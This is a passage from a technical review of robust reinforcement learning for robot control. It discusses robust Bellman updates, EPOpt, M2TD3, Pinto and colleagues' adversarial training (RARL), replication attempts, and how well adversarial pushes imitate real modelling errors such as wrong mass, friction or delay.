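| 0.60 | 1.76 |
| 0.55 | 1.88 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 2.18 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the ordinary controller already had a wide margin of robustness, and a weak adversary barely increased it. The model-free version faced a milder test, with a mass of 1.3 kg and a friction of 0.2, which it handled and its ordinary counterpart could not. Morimoto had trained its actor and disturber in turns because it was hard to tell which one's noise had caused a result.

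He also tried the method on a simulated two-joint robot that learns to stand up. Under the training conditions, the ordinary controller succeeded in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. With six times as much friction at the hip joint, the ordinary controller succeeded in 11 and the robust one still in 17. The ordinary controller's drop is too large to be luck, but the final difference of six trials could easily be. The clearest result is that the robust controller was less sensitive to friction, although its success rate was lower to begin with.

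### Fitting the robust Bellman equation to data

Another approach keeps Iyengar's robust Bellman equation but replaces the table of values with a function that has far fewer parameters than there are states, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. In each round, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation at a sample of states and then fits the function to the results.

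The fitting step can break convergence. Iyengar's proof shows that each update shrinks the largest error over all states. A least-squares fit keeps the average error on the data under control but can enlarge the error in rarely visited states. For a fixed policy, one condition that repairs the proof is

$$\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,q(s')\quad\text{for every }p\text{ in the set, with }\beta<1$$

where $q$ is the distribution that generated the data. Each update then shrinks the average error by a factor of at least $\beta$. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) proved convergence for linear features under a condition of this kind and tested their method on option pricing. The condition is demanding when the discount factor is close to one. At $\gamma=0.9$, Nature may raise the probability of a transition by at most 11 per cent, and at $\gamma=0.99$ by about 1 per cent. It is sufficient rather than necessary,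 so a method may still converge without it.

The minimum over distributions causes a separate difficulty. Iyengar's formula for relative entropy needs only averages under the nominal distribution, so in principle data from the nominal environment are enough. But in a continuous problem, the exact same state hardly ever occurs twice. With a single observed next state worth $w$, the formula becomes

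$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\{-\beta t+w\}=w$$

which is the ordinary update with no robustness left. (Here $\beta$ is again Iyengar's price.) The learner therefore has to pool evidence from similar states.

Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes this route using a fixed dataset, without further contact with the environment. Q-iteration learns a value for each pair of state and action. Chen and colleagues describe the robust version as ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a worst-case target over a set of possible transitions. Such a method depends heavily on which situations the dataset covers, because it cannot learn the value of those that are missing.

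One kind of set avoids the single-sample problem. Kumar and colleagues discuss earlier work on "contaminated" kernels, in which Nature keeps a fraction $1-c$ of the nominal distribution and replaces the rest with anything it likes. The worst replacement always puts the fraction $c$ on the worst state, so the target for one observed transition is

$$r+\gamma\bigl[(1-c)\,v(s')+c\,\min_{s''}v(s'')\bigr]$$

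Averaged over the data, this gives the right answer for any given $v$. But it relies on a crude model of error, in which every action in every state has the same chance of disaster.

### Does robust learning need more data?

Robust learning may need fewer samples with the contaminated set. If the worst state has value zero, the last term vanishes and the equation becomes the ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-c)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.05$, that factor is about 0.94, so the learner effectively looks ahead about 17 steps instead of 100. Estimation errors accumulate over fewer steps, so the learner needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, although it is estimating a different and easier quantity.

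A chi-squared set can have the opposite effect because it gives extra weight to rare outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1, except that one time in a thousand it leads to a state worth 0. The ordinary average is 0.999, and the worst-case average for a chi-squared radius of 0.02 is about 0.9945. A sample of 100 transitions misses the bad outcome about 90 per cent of the time, and the learner then estimates both averages as 1. The ordinary estimate is off by 0.001 and the robust estimate by more than five times as much. How much data a robust learner needs therefore depends on the shape of the set as well as its size.

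### Following the gradient under the worst kernel

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that raises the return, instead of choosing the best action in every state. The robust version finds the worst kernel for the current policy and follows the ordinary gradient under that kernel.

Finding the worst kernel takes most of the computation. According to Kumar and colleagues, an ordinary update with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With general convex optimisation, this rises to the order of $S^4A$ for an sa-rectangular set and $S^4A^3$ for an s-rectangular one.

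Kumar and colleagues' method brings the computation back down to $S^2A$ for the distance-based sets described in the previous section. Each next state has the same value wherever the system comes from, so the worst kernel changes the probabilities in the same pattern for every state and action, and only the size of the change differs. The method uses this shared pattern, and Kumar and colleagues report that their updates ran about a hundred times faster than earlier robust updates.

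This makes robust gradients practical to compute wherever ordinary ones are, but the stated computational complexity still grows with the square of the number of states. The method also still allows negative probabilities.

### Training on the worst simulators

A more direct method uses a simulator with adjustable physics. An engineer can set the mass and friction, run the policy for a whole episode and measure its return. The parameters stay fixed during the run, so a heavy torso is heavy in every state, and the method avoids the impossible combinations that rectangular sets allow. But it loses the recursion and its guarantee.

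*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applies CVaR to such simulators. The designer supplies a probability distribution over the physical parameters. Each round of training draws 240 simulators from it and runs the policy once in each. The algorithm keeps only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the runs and improves the policy on those. With $\epsilon=1$, it keeps every run, which is domain randomisation.

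EPOpt's objective ranks simulators by their expected return, but its algorithm ranks single runs. A run in an easy simulator can therefore land in the worst tenth by chance, so in practice EPOpt guards against a mixture of difficult physics and bad luck.

In their main test, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a simulated one-legged hopper with a 12-dimensional state, controlled through three joint torques. They varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then measured the return over a grid of parameter values.

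| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 |
| All runs ($\epsilon=1$) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| Worst half ($\epsilon=0.5$) | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 |
| Worst tenth ($\epsilon=0.1$) | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth ($\epsilon=0.05$) | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

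Varying the simulator produced the largest gain in the mean, nearly doubling it. Training on the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half did not help, and training on the worst twentieth mostly gave worse results than training on the worst tenth, likely in part because it leaves only 12 of the 240 runs to learn from.

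Because a small $\epsilon$ discards so much data, using one from the start also made learning unstable. A policy trained only on its failures has little chance to learn what succeeds. For the results in the table, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept all the runs for the first 100 rounds and used the smaller $\epsilon$ for the next 100.

They also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed, varying only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. Some robustness therefore carries over to errors the designer did not include in training.

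EPOpt can correct a badly wrong initial distribution. After each run of the policy in the target environment, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to simulators that make the observed result more likely. In one test, where the target lay far from the initial distribution, the hopper moved forward without falling after five runs in the target and did well after 11. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that a standard method learning directly in the target would need more than 20,000 runs. This comparison leaves out EPOpt's many thousands of simulated runs, which is fair if only runs in the target are hard to obtain. But the target was a simulator with the same structure, so some setting of the parameters matched it exactly.

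### Searching for the worst parameters

EPOpt finds simulator settings where the policy performs poorly by sampling many settings and discarding most of them. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses gradients to search for the worst setting. Its algorithm, M2TD3, needs a range for each parameter but no probabilities. It assumes that the real environment matches some setting within those ranges and that this setting stays fixed during an episode. The engineer must also be able to run the simulator at any setting.

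M2TD3 trains a critic that takes the physical parameters as input along with the state and action. The critic can then estimate how the return would change if, say, the pole were lighter. The algorithm simultaneously updates the policy to raise the estimated return and the parameters to lower it.

A gradient search can get stuck at a setting that is worst only among nearby settings, so M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst setting. It replaces a candidate that gets too close to another or is rarely the worst. Early in training, it draws the simulator's parameters at random from the whole range so that the critic learns about all of it. Later, it draws them mostly from around the candidates. On a pendulum with unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100 points, so the trend is plausible but not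 firmly established.

Tanabe and colleagues compared the methods on 19 tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, each with one to three unknown parameters. They trained every method ten times per task and measured worst-case performance as the lowest average return over a grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 parameter settings. M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 13 tasks and worse on six. Its average return was better on six tasks and worse on 13.

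M2TD3's strongest result was on the pendulum with unknown pole mass, where it averaged 966 and never scored below 822. Domain randomisation averaged 932 there but fell to 318 at the worst mass. On a task called Small HalfCheetah 1, however, domain randomisation had both the higher average and the higher worst-case score, 6,760 against M2TD3's 5,270. A method that optimises the worst case directly should not lose on that measure if the optimisation succeeds. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the optimisation sometimes fails because optimising a minimum is less stable than optimising an average.

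The experiments also compare static and dynamic adversaries. M3DDPG, an earlier method, assumes that the worst parameters can change at every time step. Tanabe and colleagues built a version of their method on the same learning algorithm, so that the two differed mainly in how they treat the adversary. Their version, which assumes fixed parameters, had the better worst-case performance on 17 of the 19 tasks. They attribute this to M3DDPG's extra caution, since nothing in the tests changed during an episode, although the two methods also search for the worst parameters in different ways.

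EPOpt and M2TD3 can vary only the simulator's adjustable parameters. Pinto and colleagues removed that restriction by letting a learned adversary apply forces to the robot's body.

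## How does Pinto's adversarial training work, and what did it show?

Pinto and colleagues took from H-infinity control the idea that an error in a model acts like an extra force on the modelled system. If a simulated cart has a mass of 1 kg and the real one 1.5 kg, a push of 3 newtons accelerates the simulated cart at 3 metres per second squared and the real one at only 2. An extra backward force of 1 newton would make the simulated cart move like the real one. In Pinto and colleagues' own example, the real surface has more friction than the simulated one, and the difference acts like extra forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion.

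Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that a policy able to withstand all such forces would also withstand the changes in mass and friction that the forces imitate. There are far too many possible forces to try them all at every moment of a run, so RARL trains an adversary to find the most harmful ones.

### A robot that tried to break its own grasp

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, had already used a learned adversary to train a physical robot, a two-armed Baxter, to pick up objects from a table. Earlier work used a force sensor in the gripper to judge whether a grasp had succeeded, so a grasp that barely held counted as much as a firm one. The adversary made this test stricter by trying to dislodge the object.

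One neural network examined a patch of the camera image and predicted the chance of a successful grasp at each of 18 gripper angles. If the robot managed to pick up the object, a second network chose one of 15 ways to shake the arm. In a later stage of training, the adversary instead controlled the robot's other arm and chose one of 36 ways to snatch the object. Both networks learned from the results. A failed grasp gave the first network a training target of 0, and a successful one gave it

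$$1-\alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi(u)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the predicted probability that disruption $u$ would dislodge the object, and $\alpha$ sets how much the adversary matters. With $\alpha$ at one half, a grasp that the adversary could break 80 per cent of the time has a target of 0.6, and one that it could break 10 per cent of the time has a target of 0.95. The network therefore learns to prefer firm grasps.

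Training started from 40,000 earlier grasp attempts. The adversarial version added about 9,000 attempts with shaking and then 2,000 with snatching. The baseline had no adversary but learned from 56,000 attempts in total, on the reasoning that two cooperating robots could collect data faster. During adversarial training, the gripper used 7 newtons of force, out of a maximum of 35, to give the adversary a better chance.

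The test used ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries for each. A try succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm.

| Training | Success with low grip force | Success with full grip force |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The full-force tests also used rubber finger grips and examined ten times as many image patches, so the two columns differ in more than grip force.

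Competition helped more than extra data in this experiment, but the benefit varied widely between objects. At full force, the version trained with both adversaries did better than the baseline on five objects and the same on four. On a hand tool it did worse, succeeding six times out of ten where the baseline succeeded all ten times. Adding the snatching adversary gained two more successful grasps in a hundred at full force, both of the same toy turtle.

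No adversary interfered during these tests, so they measured ordinary grasping. Each game in training had only one grasp followed by one disruption. RARL moves the idea into a simulator and extends it to tasks in which both players act at every time step.

### Two players in one simulator

At each step of RARL, both players observe the same state $s_t$. The protagonist draws an action $a^1_t$ from its policy $\mu$, and the adversary draws a force $a^2_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The simulator applies both and produces the next state. If the protagonist's reward is $r_t$, the adversary's is $-r_t$. With $T$ steps in a run, the two policies are therefore playing for

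$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

This game fits the framework of the earlier sections. If the adversary's policy stays fixed, the simulator and the adversary together form a single transition kernel:

$$P_\nu(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu(s)}\bigl[P(s,a,b,s')\bigr]$$

The uncertainty set contains every kernel that the adversary can create in this way. It is s-rectangular because the adversary can choose a different force in each state but cannot base that choice on the action the protagonist is about to take. The protagonist may therefore benefit from acting randomly, as in other s-rectangular problems, which RARL's policies can do.

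Both policies start with random parameters. The algorithm first freezes the adversary, runs the two policies together in the simulator and improves the protagonist using the recorded states and the protagonist's actions and rewards. After a set number of these updates, it freezes the protagonist, collects new runs and improves the adversary using the adversary's actions and rewards. It then repeats the cycle.

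RARL trains each player while the other is frozen, so each faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that existing algorithms can handle. This avoids solving a separate game in every state, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions. However, taking turns does not guarantee that the policies reach the max-min solution.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed opponent could simply learn to counter that opponent's habits.

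### Choosing the adversary's powers

The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues liken an adversary that has the same controls as the protagonist to a driving instructor who fights a student for control of the car. They recommend using knowledge of the task to target the protagonist's weak points instead, for example by pushing on a hopping robot's foot. An adversary in a simulator could also do things no physical opponent can, such as suddenly changing the friction or the robot's mass, but in their experiments it only applied forces.

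The limit on the adversary's force controls how cautious the protagonist becomes. With a limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always prevent success, so the protagonist has little to learn from. The limit is roughly analogous to the radius of one of Iyengar's sets, but Pinto and colleagues do not give a method for calculating it from data or report the limits they used. In Pinto's accompanying code, the limit is adjustable, and the inverted pendulum example sets it to 6.

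The right limit on the adversary's force can vary widely between tasks. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) used a limit of 0.0005 for Acrobot, a sensitive two-link arm, and 10 for a running four-legged robot. Higher forces on the sensitive tasks made the protagonist's policy collapse completely.

### The stated objective and the game

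Pinto and colleagues motivate the game with a different objective. They reject the average return over possible kernels and choose CVaR instead:

$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho\mid\rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy's return under a kernel drawn at random, and $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the cutoff for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight in the grasping experiment.) EPOpt estimates a similar quantity by running many simulators and keeping the worst runs. Pinto and colleagues argue that an adversary produces such runs directly, because it is trained to minimise the return. In their account, the force limit replaces $\alpha$, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile.

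The two objectives are related because CVaR is also a worst case, taken over limited reweightings of the possible cases. In both, an opponent with more freedom produces a more cautious policy. But CVaR's opponent can only reweight cases from a given distribution, whereas RARL's adversary creates its own disturbances. RARL's game has no distribution over kernels and no fraction $\alpha$.

A force limit cannot always stand in for a percentile. Suppose the cart experiences a steady push that is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10 newtons. A policy's score falls slightly as the push gets stronger but stays close to 100 below 9.8 newtons, then drops to 0 above that. The worst tenth of cases are those with pushes above 9 newtons. The policy scores close to 100 in four fifths of them and 0 in the rest, so its CVaR is about 80. An adversary limited to steady pushes below 9.8 newtons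 leaves the score near 100, and one with a higher limit reduces it to 0, so no limit gives a score of 80.

RARL's game is therefore closer to Iyengar's robust value than to CVaR. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) mentions a related criticism from the developers of RARARL, a risk-averse variant, that RARL does not explicitly model or optimise risk and so cannot avoid catastrophic events. RARL does lack an explicit treatment of risk, since the game scores each pair of policies by its average return over chance. But the claim that it cannot avoid catastrophic events is too strong, because an adversary that causes many failures in training gives the protagonist a reason to avoid them.

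### The experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator.

| Task | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A sideways force that keeps a pole upright | Centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Six joints of a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Two joints of a three-part body in fluid | Centre of the body |
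| Hopper | Three joints of a one-legged robot | Foot |
| Walker2d | Six joints of a two-legged walker | Both feet |

The adversary had considerable control in some tasks. On HalfCheetah, the adversary and the protagonist each set six numbers at each step. On InvertedPendulum, the adversary set two and the protagonist set one.

Both players learned by Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The baseline used TRPO without an adversary. Both RARL and the baseline trained for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks. Pinto and colleagues repeated the training with 50 random seeds for each task because reinforcement learning results can vary greatly between runs. They note that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2d usually produces a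 stable walk.

RARL needs extra runs to train the adversary, so an equal number of iterations does not mean an equal amount of simulation. Pinto and colleagues do not report how many runs each iteration used.

### Results without a disturbance

According to the abstract, the experiments "conclusively demonstrate" three advantages of RARL: more stable training, robustness to changed test conditions, and better performance even when no adversary is present. The evidence for the last claim depends on whether one compares average or best policies.

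RARL's average final return over the 50 seeds was higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, and about the same on InvertedPendulum. Pinto and colleagues show these averages only as curves, but they give numbers for each method's best policy.

| Task | Best baseline policy | Best RARL policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0 |
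| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

RARL's best policy was clearly better on two tasks, equal on one and slightly worse on two. The abstract's claim therefore holds for average performance on four of the five tasks, but not consistently for the best policies. The ± figures are standard deviations for the single best policy, so they do not show how much results varied between training runs.

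On Swimmer and Hopper, RARL's policies were better on average than the baseline's, but its best policy was not better. RARL probably raised the average by producing fewer bad policies. Plots of the returns, sorted from the worst seed to the best, support this explanation, and Pinto and colleagues report much more consistent training on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. Consistency is useful to an engineer who can do only a few training runs, but it is different from robustness to a changed environment.

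The gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d also need an explanation other than robustness. No policy can beat the nominal model's optimal policy in that model, so if adversarial training gives a higher return there, ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum. The adversary's pushes may have led the protagonist into states that it would not otherwise have explored, but random pushes might have had the same effect. Pinto and colleagues argue that a learned adversary is better than a random or fixed one, but they report no comparison with either.

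### Tests with a new adversary

To test robustness to disturbances, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies did better than the baseline's under these attacks.

This test is stricter than reusing the adversary from training, because it can reveal whether the protagonist learned to counter only that adversary. But it still favours RARL. As Pinto and colleagues acknowledge, RARL's policies had trained against similar adversaries, while the baseline had never been pushed during training. The new adversary may also have failed to find the most damaging forces.

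Pinto and colleagues also examined what the adversaries had learned. On InvertedPendulum, when the cart was still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay under the pole. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the cart could have balanced the pole by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, it pushed against gravity, which reduced friction and so imitated a slippery floor, even though the adversary could not change the friction coefficient.

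### Tests with changed mass and friction

The tests most relevant to the original hypothesis changed the robot's physics after training. Pinto and colleagues trained the policies with standard mass and friction, then varied the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso. They left out Swimmer because these changes have little effect on it. They also varied the friction coefficient for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, they varied mass and friction together as well.

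Pinto et al. report that RARL's policies generalised significantly better to new masses. When friction changed, the baseline's performance fell sharply, while RARL's was more resilient. RARL also had much higher returns for most combinations of changed mass and friction. Neither method had trained with altered mass or friction, so these results are better evidence for the hypothesis than the tests with a new adversary.

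The size of RARL's advantage is hard to judge because Pinto and colleagues show the returns only as plots, without a table or summary number. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RARL already had a higher return under standard conditions. Part of its advantage under other conditions may come from that head start, so it is fairer to compare how quickly each method's return falls as conditions change. The comparison is cleaner on Hopper, at least between the best policies, because their returns were nearly equal under standard conditions.

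Pinto and colleagues also did not compare RARL with EPOpt or domain randomisation, which train directly on varied masses and friction. Their results therefore support using an adversary over using no protection, but do not show that it is better than these alternatives.

The paper begins with the difficulty of transferring policies to the real world, but all its experiments took place in simulation. Changing one or two settings in MuJoCo leaves the rest of the simulator's physics the same, including any errors in how it models contact.

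### Attempts to reproduce the results

Virji, Alhosh and Lo, in an undated report with the same title as Pinto's paper, tried RARL on three of the five tasks. They used Pinto's published environments but replaced TRPO with two other learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO. The table gives average returns over 100 test episodes with no disturbance.

| Training | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
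| TD3 | 1,000 | 4,564 | 3,262 |
| TD3 with RARL | 1,000 | 5,122 | 3,436 |
| PPO | 977 | 668 | 705 |
| PPO with RARL | 1,000 | 686 | 1,879 |

Virji and colleagues also found that RARL with TD3 was much more robust to changes in mass. With PPO, RARL helped on InvertedPendulum and Hopper but made little difference on HalfCheetah. They concluded that their results agree with the original paper.

This is encouraging but limited support. Virji and colleagues' learning curves average five training runs, compared with Pinto's 50. The returns in their table come from repeated tests of trained agents, so they do not measure how much results might vary between training runs. PPO's low scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper suggest that training had not worked well even without an adversary, and Virji and colleagues suspect poor tuning. Their test disturbances were random forces limited to hand-chosen directions,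 which are easier to withstand than a newly trained adversary.

Reddi and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 15 control problems, with ten seeds for each. They built RARL on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards policies for keeping some randomness in their actions, and compared it with SAC alone. RARL was 10.1 per cent more robust when they varied properties such as mass and friction, but its performance was 5.7 per cent lower. They describe this as a loss of nominal performance and attribute it to strong adversarial forces that interfered with learning.

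Reddi and colleagues deliberately used strong forces and were promoting a competing method, so a gentler adversary might have done better. Their results still give reason to doubt that adversarial training generally improves performance under normal conditions. The improvement under changed physics is better supported because it appeared with TRPO, TD3 and SAC, although its size varied.

Such studies are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks, forces and learning algorithms. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) argue that the lack of standard benchmarks has made results in robust reinforcement learning hard to reproduce. Their software provides six MuJoCo tasks and the kinds of forces that Pinto's adversary used, so researchers can test different methods against the same disturbances.

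A related method, AR-A3C, has also run on hardware. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built a pendulum with two motors on the same axis, one for the protagonist and one for the adversary. AR-A3C updates both players from the same runs, which they say can halve the number of runs that RARL needs. They trained a policy for 1,500 episodes in simulation and then for about 300 more on the physical pendulum.

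They then attached weights of 20 to 80 grams to the end of the 271-gram rod. Without a weight, AR-A3C and the ordinary version, which had no adversary, performed similarly. As the weight increased, the ordinary version soon failed, while AR-A3C kept a much higher average reward. AR-A3C also recovered faster after a sudden push from the adversary's motor. These results show that adversarial training can make a simple physical system more tolerant of added weight. They do not show that the policy could have moved straight from the simulator to the hardware, because it had practised on the real pendulum first.

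## Can an adversary's forces stand in for real modelling errors?

RARL relies on the idea that a policy able to withstand pushes will also withstand errors in the simulator's physics. At any single moment, some combination of forces on the robot's parts would make its simulated motion match its real motion. But the adversary can push only at points the designer chooses, up to a fixed strength, and based only on the current state, so it can reproduce some modelling errors but not others.

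### The wrong mass

Suppose a simulator gives a block a mass of 1 kg, but the real block has a mass of 2 kg. A control force $u$ accelerates the real block at $u/2$. To slow the simulated block to match, an extra force $w$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{u+w}{1}=\frac{u}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=-\frac{u}{2}$$

An adversary limited to 1 newton can supply this force only if the control is 2 newtons or less. With a control of 6 newtons, the real block accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, but the simulated block accelerates at 5 even when the adversary pushes back as hard as it can. Training therefore understates the error most when the controller uses the most force.

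The adversary can also push with 1 newton when the control is zero, whereas a mass error then has no effect on the block. Guarding against such pushes can make the controller worse at handling the real error. Suppose the control is $u=-kx-dv$, which pulls the block towards a target like a spring of stiffness $k$ and resists its velocity $v$ with damping $d$. With $k=1$ and $d=2$, the 2 kg block overshoots the target by about 4 per cent of its starting distance, and a steady push of 1 newton holds it 1 metre away. Raising $k$ to 4 cuts that offset to 0.25 metres but increases the overshoot to about 30 per cent. More damping would reduce the overshoot. An adversary that pushes in the direction of the block's motion might lead the policy to add damping, but the force limit doesn't guarantee this.

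Limiting the adversary's force to a fraction of the control force fits this error better. If the adversary may push with up to half the control force, it can reproduce any mass from 0.67 to 2 kg at every level of control, and it cannot push when the control is zero. It can still change the ratio of its force to the control from one moment to the next, whereas a real mass stays fixed. The adversary also has to know the control to keep that ratio constant. RARL's two players act at the same time, so if the protagonist's policy is random, the adversary can predict only the average control in each state.

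### Friction, delay, sensors and misplaced forces

The same test gives different answers for other errors.

| Error | Force that would reproduce it | Can a bounded push supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mass | Proportional to the control | Only for small controls |
| Wrong sliding friction | Constant, along the line of motion | Yes, if the limit is high enough |
| Wrong drag in a fluid | Grows with speed | Only at low speed |
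| Actuator delay | Previous control minus current control | Not in general, if the adversary sees only position and velocity |
| Sensor error | Depends on how the policy reacts to the reading | Only while that reaction is small |
| Load in the wrong place | A force and a turning effect | Only from a suitable point on the body |

Sliding friction is the best case for Pinto's premise. If the true coefficient exceeds the simulated one by 0.1, an extra force of about 0.98 newtons opposes the motion of a 1 kg block on a level floor, whatever its speed. An adversary that can apply up to 1 newton can reproduce this force exactly, because the state includes the block's velocity, which determines the force's direction.

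Loss of grip is harder to imitate. A walking robot moves forward by pushing its foot back against the ground, so on ice it loses a forward force that can be as large as a sizeable fraction of its weight. The adversary on Pinto's Hopper task reduced grip by pushing the foot upwards, but the push also supports some of the robot's weight, which ice does not.

With a one-step actuator delay, the motor delivers the previous control $u_{t-1}$ instead of $u_t$, so an adversary must add a force of $u_{t-1}-u_t$ to mimic the delay. If the controller switches from 3 newtons to $-3$, that force is 6 newtons. Raising the limit on the adversary's force would not be enough if that force depends only on the robot's position and velocity, because the robot can reach the same position and velocity after different controls.

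Sensor errors can require a lower gain where pushes require a higher one. In the one-variable example from H-infinity control, the controller applies $u=-kx$. If the sensor reads $x+e$, the control changes by $-ke$, so a higher gain makes the error more harmful. A gain of 1 handled steady pushes better than a gain of 0.618, but with independent random sensor errors at each step, it gives the position about 2.2 times the variance.

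Where the adversary pushes matters because a force through a body's centre of mass does not turn it. Such a force cannot reproduce the effect of a 0.5 kg battery mounted 0.2 metres in front of the centre, which tips the body forward with a torque of about 1 newton-metre. On Hopper, Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push only the foot, but then tested policies with a changed torso mass. A push on the foot also loads the leg's joints, so it cannot in general imitate a heavier torso. RARL's better results in those tests therefore suggest that training against pushes has some general benefit, but they do not show that the pushes reproduced the modelling error.

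### Disturbing the robot's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had the adversary interfere with the protagonist's actions instead of applying outside forces. In their probabilistic version, the adversary takes over the controls with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In their noisy version, the robot always carries out a weighted average of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$. The resulting kernels are

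$$\text{probabilistic:}\quad(1-\alpha)\,P(s,a,\cdot)+\alpha\,P(s,b,\cdot)$$

$$\text{noisy:}\quad P\bigl(s,\,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b,\,\cdot\bigr)$$

Each formula generates an uncertainty set as $b$ varies, so the designer has to choose only $\alpha$. The probabilistic set resembles the "contaminated" kernels described earlier, in which Nature replaces a fixed fraction of the nominal distribution with any other distribution. Here the replacement must be one that the robot's own actions could cause, so the adversary can make a walking robot stumble but cannot move it across the room.

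The reward also depends on which action the robot carries out, so the robust Bellman equation for the probabilistic version is

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]\Bigr]+\alpha\min_b\Bigl[r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,b]\Bigr]$$

The two players' choices appear in separate terms, so neither gains from randomising and it does not matter who commits first. The adversary affects the best action only through the values of later states. A state near the edge of a table has a low value because one bad action there loses a lot of reward, so the policy avoids the edge.

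The protagonist may need to randomise in the noisy version, which mixes the two actions before the physics takes effect. Tessler and colleagues prove this using a problem with one state, actions between $-1$ and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the combined action. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the protagonist always chooses 1, the adversary chooses $-1$, which makes the combined action 0.8 and the reward 0.64. If the protagonist tosses a coin between 1 and $-1$, the adversary cannot push the average reward below 0.81.

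The noisy version handles the wrong mass somewhat better than a fixed force limit does. With $\alpha=0.1$ and equal maximum force in both directions, it can imitate any mass from 1 to 1.25 kg, whatever force the protagonist applies. Imitating a 2 kg block requires $\alpha=0.25$, but the highest value Tessler and colleagues tried was 0.2. The noisy version cannot imitate a lighter block when the protagonist applies maximum force, because the average of two actions never exceeds the maximum. It can still push when the protagonist does nothing. Because both versions work through the robot's motors, neither can reproduce a gust of wind on the torso of a robot whose motors act only at its joints.

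### Results for action-robust training

Tessler and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains deterministic policies for continuous actions. They chose their settings on Hopper by testing policies on masses absent from training, with five training runs per combination. The probabilistic version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its results showed no clear pattern and could change radically with small changes in the settings.

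Tessler and colleagues then used $\alpha=0.1$ for both versions on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. In most tasks both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, with or without disturbances. These tasks are better evidence than Hopper because they weren't used to choose the settings. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggest that the settings from Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the protagonist to learn to balance the pole.

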